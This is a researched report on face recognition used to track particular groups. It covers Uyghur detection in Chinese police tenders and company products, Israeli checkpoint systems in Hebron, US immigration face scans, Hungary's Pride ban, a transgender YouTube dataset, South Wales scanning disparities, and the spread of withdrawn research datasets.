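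Respondents were less strict about research into sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity and sexual identity. About 15 percent would not allow it at all, while over 40 percent would require informed consent. Moreau therefore seems to go further than most of his colleagues in wanting to block some kinds of study outright, though most share his unease about vulnerable groups. Anil Jain, one of the best-known researchers in biometrics, warned against letting bad actions "curtail scientific exchange".

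A slight majority of respondents considered ethical peer review a good way to prevent breaches, and more than 40 percent supported more diligence and retraction by journals. On datasets in general, 193 of the 480 wanted specific consent from the people pictured. Others thought complying with the image's licence was enough, a standard most web-scraped datasets could meet far more easily.

Two-thirds of the respondents worked in Europe or North America, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion in Chinese laboratories. It does suggest that many of the researchers who read and review such papers hold views that conflict with Wiley's 2019 defence.

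### Police ask for a Uyghur label

Police documents give the clearest evidence that Chinese police wanted face recognition to identify people's ethnicity. In December 2017 IPVM found a draft standard from China's Ministry of Public Security for face recognition in surveillance systems. Healy quotes a line from its list of facial attributes: "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)". The ministry never published that draft. A similar standard published in 2017 lists "ethnicity" and "skin color" but no specific group. A Xinjiang police standard calls for a score from 0 to 100 for how likely a person is to belong to an ethnic group, which it also doesn't specify.

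Officially these features are only "recommended". A supplier of the standards told IPVM to treat them as mandatory.

The draft required an accuracy of only 70 percent, IPVM reported in a 2019 article on Uyghur detection projects. If software correctly classified 70 percent of Uyghurs and 70 percent of everyone else, only about 2 percent of the people it flagged as Uyghur would be Uyghur in a crowd that was 1 percent Uyghur. Officials who wrote such a rule either hadn't done this calculation or weren't very concerned about stopping the wrong people.

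Asher-Schapiro's *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs* names Uniview, Hikvision and Dahua, three of the country's large camera makers, as companies that helped to write the standards. In its reply, Dahua denied helping to draft standards for detecting individual ethnic groups and said it had no part in the section of the document that mentions ethnic groups, but it did not deny working on the rest.

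Buyers then put the feature into tenders, the public documents in which agencies describe what they want to buy. IPVM listed twelve government projects between January 2018 and October 2019 that required Uyghur detection, all of them outside Xinjiang. They included projects in districts of Beijing and Chongqing and in rural counties in Zhejiang and Fujian, as well as a scheme to modernise old housing estates in Jiangsu. Most of the buyers were police, but one was a court in Yulin, in the far south, which wanted software to label faces as "Uyghur, Han". Another project equipped a squad of armed police in Qingdao.

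Mozur's investigation for the *New York Times* drew on police databases, procurement papers and interviews with five people who knew the systems. It found that almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought the technology since 2018, according to The China Project's *‘Automated racism’*. His count probably overlaps with IPVM's, so the two can't simply be added together.

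A tender proves that an official asked for a feature, but the supplier may have delivered one that barely worked, and officers may never have switched it on. Greg Walton, a specialist in Chinese surveillance who studies live police databases, told Asher-Schapiro that many of them have fields for details such as race and eyebrow length, but that these are not always filled in. He saw the standards as a record of what the government hopes to collect.

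### What the companies offered, and how they replied

In January 2018 Huawei, China's biggest technology company, tested whether Megvii's face recognition software would run on its video equipment. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) reports that Huawei's testers verified dozens of "basic functions", including a "Uyghur alert", which Megvii's software passed. The test report was marked confidential, but IPVM found it on Huawei's public website through a Google search almost three years later.

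Huawei deleted the report and said it was "simply a test" that had seen no real-world application. A week later it added that it does not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii said that it does not design its products to target or label ethnic groups, and would not discuss the document on the record. Neither company denied that the report was genuine, according to The Standard's *Huawei and Megvii tested software to alert police to Uighurs report says*. The deleted report does not say whether or where anyone installed this combination of products, so Huawei's first answer could be true. But that answer is hard to reconcile with the report's list of basic functions, because engineers seldom test a function that no customer is expected to want.

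In November 2020 an engineer, Serge Bazanski, noticed that code Dahua had posted on GitHub included an ethnicity setting for Uyghurs. Dahua took the code down and said that it "does not sell products that feature [an] ethnicity-focused recognition function". Three months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Major camera company can sort people by race* (2021) included screenshots from IPVM of support documents for Dahua's police software, which described a "real-time warning for Uighurs". Biometric Update reported that a similar warning for "non-local Uyghurs" was marked as passed in an internal test report from March 2019. Dahua eventually accepted that the wording was authentic and, according to Biometric Update, thanked IPVM in 2022 for pointing out what it called an error in the documentation.

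A face does not show where a person is registered to live. To give the "non-local" warning, the system would have to classify the face as Uyghur and also find the person in an official record, or at least fail to find them in a list of residents. Dahua's documents also mention "Uighurs with hidden terrorist inclinations", which a face cannot show either. The Los Angeles Times could not establish whether police had used any of these features.

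Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, advertised a camera as able to tell Uyghurs from Han. According to a 2019 article by IPVM, Hikvision claimed on the product page that the camera was at least 90 percent accurate for ethnicity and several other attributes. The page had been online for seven months, including the weeks after the US government put the company on a trade blacklist. When IPVM asked about the page, Hikvision removed it and declined to comment.

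Alibaba's Uyghur detection feature was part of a product for screening online content, so it could in principle pick out Uyghurs who had never walked past a surveillance camera. A programming guide for the company's cloud service lists "Is [the face] Uyghur?" among the checks that the software could run on an image. Healy takes this to mean that customers could flag pictures or videos with Uyghur faces for review or removal. In December 2020, Alibaba said that it was dismayed, that its cloud division had developed the feature in a testing environment, that no customer had deployed it, and that it had eliminated the ethnic tag.

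Software from Tiandy, a large camera maker, classified people's race as "yellow", "black", "white" or "the Uyghurs". A patent application by SenseTime, a face recognition company, includes the example of searching for a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard. Companies file patents for many things they never build, but by 2019 the Uyghur label had become an ordinary setting in this industry, like the ones for beards and glasses.

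One company, SenseTime, pulled back in 2019 by selling its 51 percent stake in a "smart policing" venture in Xinjiang to its local partner, Leon. Leon said the venture would continue and that its research team had already mastered the key technologies.

### Systems known to have run

The best evidence of actual use comes from Sanmenxia, a city in central China. Its police database, which Mozur examined, had tags for each face, and Gizmodo lists three of them: "rec_gender", "rec_sunglasses" and "rec_uygur". The 2,834 flags in more than 500,000 scans came from the last tag. Retellings often confuse the two figures. Gizmodo wrote that police had identified Uyghur residents 500,000 times, whereas Hong Kong Free Press (2019) correctly described 500,000 scans of whether residents were Uyghurs.

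In February 2019, Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, found that SenseNets, a Shenzhen company that sold face recognition to police, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held records on about 2.6 million people, with identity card numbers, home addresses, dates of birth and photographs. It also held about 6.7 million location records from a single day, many of them in Xinjiang. Cameras had logged people at places including hotels, police stations and mosques. SenseNets cut off access after Gevers reported the leak. Like SenseTime, the company had used the DukeMTMC dataset in its research.

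The tracking exposed by the SenseNets leak did not require an ethnicity classifier. The database recorded the movements of named people, and where most of the people on camera are Uyghur, police do not need software to guess who is Uyghur. The same is true of a $46 million project that Hikvision won in Moyu, a county in Xinjiang. Healy reports that the contract called for face recognition cameras at the entrances of all 967 mosques there. Classifiers seem to have been more useful to police elsewhere in China, where Uyghurs are few and the local force may have no list of them. That would explain why all twelve tenders on IPVM's list came from outside Xinjiang.

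Police could also combine the two methods on a smaller scale. A tender described in IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* called for a map showing the exact latitude and longitude of its targets.

### The government's position

China's Foreign Ministry called the report on Huawei and Megvii "purely slander" in a fax to the American broadcaster CNBC in December 2020. It said that China uses face recognition in public places to prevent crime, as countries in Europe and America do, and that the measures are "not targeting any particular ethnic groups". The Ministry of Public Security did not answer Mozur's request for comment. The government denies mistreating anyone in Xinjiang and describes the camps as vocational training, part of a fight against Islamic extremism.

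The Foreign Ministry's statement is hard to believe when Chinese police forces and courts have published tenders that name Uyghurs, and only Uyghurs. A Uyghur alarm also can't distinguish terrorists from other Uyghurs, which weakens the appeal to terrorism. Uyghur extremists have carried out attacks, and deadly ethnic riots broke out in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, in 2009, so a government could argue openly that it has to watch the group such attackers come from. But attackers are a minute fraction of 11 million people, so practically everyone the alarm correctly identifies as Uyghur is innocent. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told IPVM that this was much stronger than racial profiling, because it used automated technology to target one group for persecution.

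### What has come out since

Most of the documents above date from 2017 to 2020, when the camps held the most people and journalists were paying close attention. Purchases continued after that. In June 2024 the German outlet Table.Media published findings from five police tenders in Shanghai, Zhejiang and the southwestern city of Chengdu, the latest dating from 2023. According to ANI, an Indian news agency that summarised the report, police in all five tenders sought software that identifies Uyghurs and alerts officers.

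In the 2023 tender, police in Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, sought software that would analyse pictures from 3,700 cameras, recognise where Uyghurs were and whom they met, and raise an alarm in real time. It would also compare each face with the police's own database to retrieve the person's details. Fourteen police stations, detention centres and traffic police offices were to use it. In this design, a classifier first narrows a city crowd to a few faces, and a recognition system then identifies them from the database. A wrong alarm is a minor problem for this design, because the second step may show within moments that the person is registered as Han.

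In October 2026 C4ADS, a research group in Washington, published a much larger study of procurement, *Monitoring the Frontier* by Mishel Kondi. It covers 346,298 government records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, some as recent as January 2026. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) lists some of the official phrases that C4ADS searched for, including "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". If buyers mean this literally, they want software that reacts to anyone who does not look Han, including Kazakhs and Tibetans as well as Uyghurs. The search phrase indicates that officials use the term, but not how many contracts contain it or whether the alarms exist.

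C4ADS used a stricter method for the study's main figures. Introvigne (2026) explains in *The Paper Trail of Repression* that C4ADS drew up a list of 165 Chinese terms connected with digital surveillance, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged only records with at least two of them, because a single term might appear in an order for school computers. In Xinjiang this produced 368 contracts, 55 of which listed a police bureau as the buyer. These contracts cover digital surveillance in general, and many may have nothing to do with faces. C4ADS also warns that the most sensitive contracts may never appear on public websites. The total therefore can't be used as a count of Uyghur detection systems, and it probably understates the number of surveillance contracts. The records do show that Chinese authorities were still buying surveillance technology for Xinjiang in the mid-2020s,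 and which companies sold it to them.

### Did the Dalian photographs reach the police?

No source has shown that any picture from Dalian was used in a police product, and there are several reasons to doubt that the pictures would have been very useful in one.

The dataset contains no Han Chinese faces, but police cameras in Shanghai or Sanmenxia have to pick out Uyghurs in a Han crowd. Software trained only to tell Uyghurs from Tibetans and Koreans would have had no training on the faces it would process most often. A developer could easily have added Han faces from elsewhere, but would also have needed many more Uyghur faces, which are harder to get. Healy estimated that a working detector would need thousands of Uyghur faces, and the Dalian dataset had 100, all of young people in good light looking straight at the lens. Two-thirds of the dataset shows groups for which IPVM, writing in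 2021, had found no ethnicity detection on the market.

The timing also counts against a direct link, though less than it first seems. Megvii's software passed its Uyghur test seven months before Wiley published the paper, and the ministry had drafted its standard even earlier. But if the photographs were in use by 2010, researchers had been publishing on these faces for years before the police wrote their standards, and a company could have read the earlier papers or asked for the images.

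The Chinese state funded the Dalian research and also bought the cameras, and in both cases someone had decided that software should identify Uyghurs by their faces. Readers have tended to connect the two, perhaps partly because Mozur, when his article came out, posted on Twitter a sample of Uyghur faces from a research paper on recognising them. The picture illustrated the technology well, but it was not evidence of what data the police's software had been trained on.

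Companies had better sources of faces. Police databases already hold identity card photographs alongside each person's official ethnicity, and firms that run surveillance projects in Xinjiang can collect millions of street images, although nobody outside the firms knows which of these sources they used for training. One clue is a set of job advertisements that IPVM found for a "Hikvision Xinjiang Research Institute". The staff would live and work at an armed police camp in Urumqi and would mainly label images and video samples, manual work that a new classifier depends on. Hikvision deleted the advertisements and said that the jobs were meant to serve commercial customers and that the institute did not exist. It is not known which projects the labels were for. The advertisements required applicants to be Han, so if the work included marking who was Uyghur, the software would have learned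 from the judgments of people who were not Uyghur.

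## Which other groups have been watched through collections of their faces?

Most of the well-documented cases outside China involve face recognition with a government's gallery of named people. Israeli soldiers photograph Palestinians in the West Bank to add them to one. US immigration agents search several with a phone app, and a 2025 Hungarian law let police use face recognition to look for people who attended a banned Pride march. The exception is a dataset that university researchers made from transgender people's YouTube videos. Police in South Wales, by comparison, search an ordinary collection of custody photographs but scan ethnic minorities far more often than white people.

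### Palestinians in Hebron

Hebron is a Palestinian city in the West Bank, which Israel has occupied since 1967. Under a 1997 agreement Israel kept full control of a district called H2, where about 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers live. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes three surveillance systems that Israeli forces use there, called Wolf Pack, Blue Wolf and Red Wolf.

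Wolf Pack is a database that covers only Palestinians, and the Israeli army wants it to hold a profile of every Palestinian in the West Bank. A profile can include photographs, an address, relatives, permits, car number plates and whether the person is wanted. Israel's internal security service, Shin Bet, shares control of the information. A soldier who stopped somebody used to phone a "war room", where an operator looked the person up and said whether to let them pass or arrest them. People often waited a very long time for the answer.

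Blue Wolf is a phone app that lets soldiers look people up without making a call. A soldier photographs a face, and the app returns the person's details and an instruction, such as to detain, arrest or release them. It also collects new photographs. In 2020 commanders in Hebron told soldiers to register as many Palestinians as possible. Two soldiers who served there that year told Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation of former soldiers, that the app ranked units by how many faces they had captured and that commanders gave prizes to the winners. The best weekly scores seem to have been above 1,000.

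Soldiers took some of these pictures during raids on homes. In what the army calls intelligence mapping, they enter a house at night, without suspecting anyone in it, and record the building and its residents. In September 2021 the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem published a video of soldiers lining up a family, including children, outside their home for photographs. The general in charge of the army's Central Command had ordered an end to such raids.

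Red Wolf works at checkpoints. Anyone entering the turnstile has to stand in front of cameras, and the computer shows the soldier a face and, if it finds a match, a name and a colour. Green means the person may pass. If the software does not recognise the face, the person may be stuck until a soldier checks their identity card. The soldier can then link the card's number to the new photograph so that the software recognises the person next time. A commander told Breaking the Silence that his battalion held a competition to enter the most new names.

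Soldiers call this teaching the computer, and Amnesty International calls it training the algorithm. The soldiers may just be adding people to a gallery, which requires no retraining. A research dataset might have helped to train the software behind Red Wolf, but it could not have supplied the faces and names of Hebron's residents. The soldiers collected those, and the army decides who may see them.

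Only Palestinian residents of H2 have to use these checkpoints, and many cross them to reach work, school or a doctor. Settlers use other roads. An activist with Youth Against Settlements, a local group, said that about ten of its members are banned from the area and that soldiers throw out any they recognise. The activist added that soldiers behave differently after a scan shows them a person's information. The system can make crossing quicker for other people, and two residents said that soldiers had identified them without asking for documents. More reliable recognition would probably shorten the wait for people with permission and make it harder for banned people to get through, and neither group can refuse the scan.

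Most of this evidence comes from residents and former soldiers, through organisations that oppose Israel's conduct in the West Bank. However, several soldiers separately gave matching accounts, and Israeli forces made an instructional video about Blue Wolf. The connection between Red Wolf and the other two systems is less certain. Amnesty International infers it because soldiers at the checkpoints see the same kinds of information that Wolf Pack holds. Amnesty could not establish which companies supply the software. In East Jerusalem, it found cameras made by Hikvision, the Chinese company that also advertised Uyghur detection. It suspects that these cameras feed Mabat 2000, a separate face recognition network run by Israeli police there, but could not confirm this.

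Amnesty International wrote to the Israeli government about two weeks before publishing its report and had received no reply by publication. The army then said that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. The army's security concerns are real. In 2015 Palestinians stabbed soldiers and settlers in a wave of attacks, and the army says the cameras in Hebron help soldiers respond faster and identify individuals. Amnesty International accepts that some Israeli restrictions may have had legitimate security aims, but it considers them grossly disproportionate and part of a system of apartheid, a charge Israel rejects.

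The threat of stabbings could justify a watchlist of suspects, but it is a much weaker argument for a gallery of every Palestinian in the territory. The prizes weaken that argument further, because a soldier trying to get a high score has no reason to be selective about whom he photographs.

### Migrants and bystanders in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use the Mobile Fortify app on the street. When an agent points a phone at someone's face, the app returns biographical details from government databases, including whether the person has a deportation order. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that agents have also used it on American citizens and that the app has made mistakes.

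Published figures for the size of the gallery differ. According to Democracy Now!, the app searches 200 million images. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) puts the number of images in the databases of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent department of both agencies, at more than 1.2 billion. Both figures could be right if the app searches only part of what the department holds.

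Even with the smaller figure of 200 million images, the software needs a very low error rate. If single comparisons produce a false match once in 20 billion, the formula for false matches in a large gallery gives a person who is not in the gallery a 1 percent chance of being matched to someone who is. At an error rate of one in a billion, the chance rises to about 18 percent. These are rough estimates, and errors are probably more likely when agents take pictures by phone, outdoors and often of unwilling people.

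Nobody can tell a person's immigration status from their face, so agents who use face scans to find migrants have to scan citizens too. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation in Washington, describes an internal DHS privacy document under which people cannot opt out and ICE keeps the data for 15 years, even for citizens and lawful permanent residents.

Agents relied heavily on the app during Operation Metro Surge in early 2026, when DHS sent thousands of agents to Minneapolis and other places in Minnesota. Gurmu and colleagues report that the city estimates the operation led to 4,000 arrests and cost residents and the city government $700 million. It isn't clear how many of the arrests began with a scan. Agents sought out people in places they thought were immigrant spaces, and also approached protesters and people observing them.

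One observer, a woman in Minneapolis, said that an agent she had never met walked up to her car and addressed her by name. According to McCray Jones, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Wisconsin, the agent told her that he was using face recognition and recording her. He could also have looked up her number plate, so her story does not prove that the app recognised her. But agents do use the app on protesters, according to federal records reviewed by Bloomberg News. The app was introduced to find migrants, and agents can evidently also use it to identify people who object to how the government treats migrants.

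Gurmu and colleagues, who campaign for migrants' rights, argue that Black migrants suffer most from this surveillance. They point out that face recognition has historically been less accurate on darker skin, and that police and immigration officers already watch Black and Latino neighbourhoods more closely. These patterns make the conclusion plausible, but a breakdown of scans by race, like the one for South Wales, would test it directly.

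The government has not scaled back its use of face recognition since Minnesota. An internal DHS document that Cox obtained describes a plan to give a second app to potentially more than a thousand local police forces, so officers can check people's immigration status by scanning their faces. Nate Wessler of the ACLU called the document "embarrassingly cursory" and warned that local police have no training in immigration decisions. CBP had already provided an app for state and local forces in November 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Two months earlier, ICE signed a contract with Clearview AI, which built its gallery by scraping photographs from the web. The contract lets ICE look for people who have never applied for a visa or been near a border post.

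Illinois sued the Department of Homeland Security in January 2026, and Minnesota brought a parallel case. According to Biometric Update, the Illinois suit's claims about biometrics centre on the Mobile Fortify app. In February the government's lawyers told the court they would seek dismissal, arguing that the court had no jurisdiction and that Illinois had not stated a valid claim, according to Mustafa's (2026) case summary, *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*. These arguments leave open how the government would justify the scans. The case was still undecided in March. A civil rights group has separately sued for records on how agents use the app, according to *Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify* by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

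All the galleries in this case except Clearview's belong to the government. Many of the people in them had no real choice about being photographed, since travellers who refuse may be unable to get a visa or cross a border. Gurmu and colleagues point out that agencies can keep what they collect in one encounter and reuse it in another.

### People at Pride in Hungary

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches, on the grounds of protecting children, and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who went anyway. Participants could be fined up to 200,000 forints, about €500. The state already had a collection of faces to search, because it stores facial data from identity documents.

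That gallery includes people of every sexual orientation and does not label anyone as gay. Police could still single out gay people by pointing cameras at the march, though they would also identify many heterosexual supporters. Budapest Pride went ahead that June with an enormous crowd, and in July police said they would not take action against the participants. Even if police never ran a search, the threat of being identified may have kept some people at home, particularly those who had not told their families or employers that they were gay.

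### Transgender people in a research dataset

In the early 2010s, many transgender people posted "transition timelines" on YouTube, videos showing how they changed over a year or more of hormone replacement therapy (HRT). They made the videos largely for one another, because such information was hard to find elsewhere. Researchers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, led by Karl Ricanek, used frames from 38 people's videos to build the HRT Transgender Dataset, which has more than a million images. They put information about the dataset online in 2013 and offered it to other researchers.

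The images were meant for developing and testing face recognition that still works after hormones have changed a face. Ricanek said publicly that terrorists might take hormones to cross the US border without matching their identity documents. Better software of this kind could help a transgender woman whom passport gates no longer recognise. It could also help the police link her face to a record under her old name, revealing that she is transgender. The police could apply a model trained on the dataset to any transgender person, not only the 38 people in it.

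Os Keyes, who had brought the Dalian paper to public attention, later worked with Austin to trace what had happened to the images. For *Feeling fixes* (2022), they used North Carolina's public records law to obtain about 90 emails from 2013 to 2017. They then compared the emails with what the dataset's creators had told journalists and the people in the videos.

The dataset's creators had said the videos carried Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. But every video Keyes and Austin could identify carried YouTube's standard licence, which at the time prohibited reuse outside the site. The creators had also said they contacted the people in the videos, though in 2015 Gayathri Mahalingam, a member of the team, told another researcher that he could not show the images publicly because the team had compiled them without the subjects' written agreement.

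Ricanek had told journalists that the team shared only links to the videos and stopped doing so in 2014, but the link recipients received led to a Dropbox folder containing the complete video files. The team was still giving researchers access in 2017, and the folder could still be opened without a password in April 2021.

People stayed in the dataset even after their videos were deleted from YouTube. In February 2015, Mahalingam asked Ricanek whether she could send someone cropped images from the dataset. She noted that 13 of the videos had gone offline and that, technically, the team could not share those images without permission. Ricanek told her to go ahead but said he did not want to make a habit of doing it for everyone.

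The team did require applicants to complete a release agreement. The university's records contain 16 requests from 15 institutions in seven countries, and the team approved all 16. The applicants worked in fields including computer vision, psychology and marketing, and some wanted the data for undergraduate projects. When Ricanek withdrew the dataset, these records could have helped him ask recipients to delete their copies, but the few recipients who answered Keyes and Austin said that he had never asked them to.

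Some copies had spread further by then. One recipient, who had applied as a doctoral student, became a professor elsewhere and gave the dataset to his own students. A Norwegian group published work using the dataset, although none of its members had applied for it. The group had earlier collaborated with an approved recipient in India, who presumably passed it on.

The university had not considered the project eligible for ethical review. Keyes and Austin showed how easily somebody could identify the people in its dataset. Starting from links almost ten years old, they reconstructed 29 videos, and in 17 cases they found a name, an email address or another social media account. They wrote to seven people to tell them about the dataset, but none replied.

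Ricanek apologised to people who complained that nobody had contacted them, and called the lack of contact an error. He did not answer questions from the auditors, Keyes and Austin. Both are transgender and write openly about their suspicion and anger during the work, so they were not neutral. But their main findings rest on the university's own emails and on a web link that anybody could have opened.

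The documented harm is that people lost control of their pictures. Published papers still contain before-and-after pictures of people who shared them for a different purpose, and some of those people no longer have the identity under which the papers show them. The known recipients were academics, and there is no documented case of police using the dataset to stop or identify a transgender person. Unlike in the other cases, a small group of researchers decided whose faces to collect, approved every applicant and could have written to all 16 applicants afterwards.

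### Uneven scanning in South Wales

Police officers in South Wales can photograph a person with a phone and compare the face with custody photographs and other databases. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* describes this as a way to identify someone who cannot or will not give a name, without taking them to a police station.

South Wales Police officers scanned the faces of 257 adults and 14 children in 2025, including two children under ten. People from ethnic minorities made up 24 percent of the people scanned but about 7 percent of the local population. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the force's internal figures through a freedom of information request, and the *Guardian* reported them in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026).

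The size of the gap depends on what one compares the scans with. Relative to the population, ethnic minority people were scanned about four times as often as everyone else:

(24 ÷ 7) ÷ (76 ÷ 93) ≈ 4.2

Officers do not choose people at random from the population, however, so arrests may be a fairer comparison. Ethnic minority people account for 11 percent of arrests in the area. Using shares of arrests (11 and 89 percent) instead of shares of the population (7 and 93 percent) lowers the ratio to about 2.6, which is still large. If scans had followed the same pattern as arrests, about 30 of the 271 people would have been from ethnic minorities, but about 65 were. Chance would almost never produce such a difference. Arrests are not a neutral baseline either, since officers also decide whom to arrest.

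This doesn't prove that officers chose people because of their ethnicity. If they use the app mostly in Cardiff, which is more diverse than the rest of the area, that would explain part of the gap. Some groups may also be less willing to give the police their names, or officers may be more likely to doubt the names they give. A scan can also be in a person's interest. About one in ten was for a suspected missing person, and officers used the app about once a fortnight to identify a dead person. But more than half were of people suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or breaching bail. When the app found a match, officers made an arrest in 48 percent of cases and took no further action in a third.

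The force accepts that the figures raise "concerns about disproportionality". It says that the number of searches is small, that each depends on the circumstances and that supervisors check them. It has promised to keep reviewing its approach. Big Brother Watch had raised the problem when the force launched the app in December 2024. The group said that data from the trial already showed officers scanning ethnic minorities disproportionately, and that each search would include thousands of custody photographs that the police held unlawfully.

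In Hebron, the database covers only Palestinians, so the system would single them out even if every soldier used it impartially. The South Wales gallery contains people of every background, and most of the inequality arises when an officer decides whom to photograph. The gallery may add a little to it, because if 11 percent of people arrested are from ethnic minorities, they are probably overrepresented among the custody photographs too, which makes both correct and false matches more likely for them. Alvi Choudhury, a man of South Asian heritage, told the *Guardian* that police arrested him in February 2026 for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after software confused him with another South Asian man in a custody database.

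Better records of who is scanned, and supervisors who act on them, could narrow the gap in South Wales. In November 2026 the British government announced an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). The *Guardian* reports that the watchdog will be able to stop a force that breaks the rules. The same measures would do little in Hebron, because the soldiers building a gallery of Palestinians' faces are following instructions.

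### Which cases a dataset creator could have reached

In the four government cases, officials either took the photographs or already had them, so no researcher could have kept those faces out of the gallery. Research datasets may have helped train or test the recognition software, but suppliers seldom publish what they trained it on. The last column of the table therefore covers only the images of the people being watched, not the software's training data.

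| Whose faces | Role of the images | Who held them | Could a research creator's rules have reached them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinians in Hebron | Gallery of one group | Israeli army and Shin Bet | No. Soldiers took the photographs |
| Migrants and bystanders in the United States | General gallery, searched mainly to find migrants | Federal agencies; Clearview AI for scraped photographs | No |
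| People at Pride in Hungary | General gallery, with police free to search it for marchers | Hungarian state | No |
| Transgender people on YouTube | Training set and benchmark | University laboratory, then approved recipients and others | Yes, when collecting, approving requests and withdrawing |
| People scanned in South Wales | General gallery, searched unevenly | Police | No. Officers chose whom to scan |

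## Where did openly released face datasets go, and did withdrawing them stop their use?

American researchers put the image datasets DukeMTMC, Brainwash, MS-Celeb-1M and MegaFace online in 2015 and 2016. Surveillance companies, military universities and police forces were among those that later obtained copies. The creators withdrew all four in 2019 and 2020, but other researchers kept using the images, mostly through derivatives and trained models, and papers published in 2026 still rely on some of them.

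### How Harvey traced the users

Most of the evidence about who used the datasets comes from Adam Harvey, who ran a tracing project with the technologist Jules LaPlace. *Origins and Endpoints* describes how he searched the papers citing each dataset and counted only those whose research required the images themselves. He excluded papers that only mentioned the dataset in passing or only used a model somebody else had trained on it. He placed each user on a map by the institution named at the top of the paper.

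A paper that passes this test is good evidence that a group had the images. It is much weaker evidence of surveillance, because a company can publish research that never goes into a product. The method also misses users who do not publish, and it depends on citation records that can change. After Harvey reported that Chinese military researchers had used Brainwash, the links from their two papers to the dataset's own paper disappeared from Semantic Scholar, the academic search engine he relied on. Harvey's *Brainwash Dataset* (2021) calls the effect censorship but does not establish who removed the links or why.

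### Students on a campus and customers in a café

In March 2014 eight cameras at Duke University in North Carolina filmed students walking between classes. Each camera recorded 85 minutes of video, for a total of more than two million frames showing about 2,000 people. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation paid for the work, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). The researchers released the footage in 2016 as DukeMTMC, a benchmark for software that tracks people across several cameras.

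DukeMTMC was not made for face recognition, and Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, said he had never worked on it. The dataset became a popular benchmark for person re-identification, which means finding the same person again in pictures from different cameras, often by clothes and build when the face is hidden. Police who have recognised a face at one camera could use re-identification to follow that person across other cameras. Other researchers also turned the footage into face data. According to Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021), the students' faces ended up in QMUL-SurvFace, a dataset for recognising faces in low-resolution surveillance images. SeeQuestor, a company that supplies Scotland Yard and the Queensland police, partly funded QMUL-SurvFace.

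Harvey verified 143 papers from China that used DukeMTMC, nearly half of the world total, and 57 from the United States. The Chinese users included two military universities and the companies Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk, which all supplied face recognition to Chinese police. SenseNets, whose leaked database recorded the movements of people in Xinjiang, used the images of Duke students in a 2018 re-identification paper with SenseTime. Microsoft and IBM also used the dataset, and the US Department of Homeland Security carried out or supported work with it.

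DukeMTMC already suited these groups' purposes. It offered data that a company would need to develop software for following people through a city. Harvey points out that Chinese companies had the same technical reasons for using it as American and European ones, and that its creators had written about surveillance and security applications.

Duke's ethics board had approved filming in a defined indoor space and sharing the data with other researchers only on request. The team filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. In a letter to the student newspaper, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), Tomasi apologised and took full responsibility. He also wrote that posters at every entrance had told people how to have their data erased, and that nobody had asked. The university closed the website on 25 April 2019. "We have no way of knowing how it was used," a vice president told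 The Duke Chronicle. Under the approved plan, the team would at least have known who had requested the data.

Stanford researchers built the Brainwash dataset from a webcam that streamed live on the internet from the BrainWash café in San Francisco. They collected 11,917 images from three days in October and November 2014 and marked nearly 82,000 heads in them so that software could learn to find people in a crowded room. Clips from the dataset show customers milling about and ordering coffee or muffins, according to The Stanford Daily's *As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions* (2020).

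Software usually has to find a face before it can recognise it, though finding a head does not identify anyone. Harvey traced Brainwash to two 2016 and 2017 papers from China's National University of Defense Technology, and to a 2018 Megvii paper that used the café images to test how well its head detection worked in a new setting. Stanford removed the dataset in June 2019. By the end of September, the developers of a head detection program had uploaded a copy to GitHub.

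### Faces from the web

MS-Celeb-1M was much larger, with about 10 million images of about 100,000 people. Microsoft researchers gathered the images from the web and released them in 2016, along with a list of one million names, most of them without pictures. Harvey's *Microsoft Celeb* (2021) explains that Microsoft hoped the images of the first 100,000 people would help researchers learn to recognise everyone on the list.

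Microsoft used the word "celebrity" loosely. Most of the people pictured were actors, but Harvey also counted 69,219 images of 798 journalists and found pictures of the Chinese artist Ai Weiwei and the women's rights activist Manal al-Sharif. Because users could link the pictures to names, the dataset could in principle serve as a gallery of journalists and dissidents as well as a training set. There is no evidence that anyone used it that way, and a government can easily find a picture of a prominent critic elsewhere. A ready-made folder of a hundred labelled pictures would save more work for less famous people.

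Researchers from SenseTime, Megvii, Huawei, Hitachi, Canon and IBM used MS-Celeb-1M. So did members of the National University of Defense Technology, in a joint paper with Microsoft researchers in Asia. The paper most relevant to ethnic surveillance, from SenseTime, describes software that infers race, narrow eyes and the size of the nose and chin. Such software could be used to target vulnerable ethnic groups, as Harvey warns, but CelebA has similar labels, so the researchers may just have been using a standard list of facial attributes.

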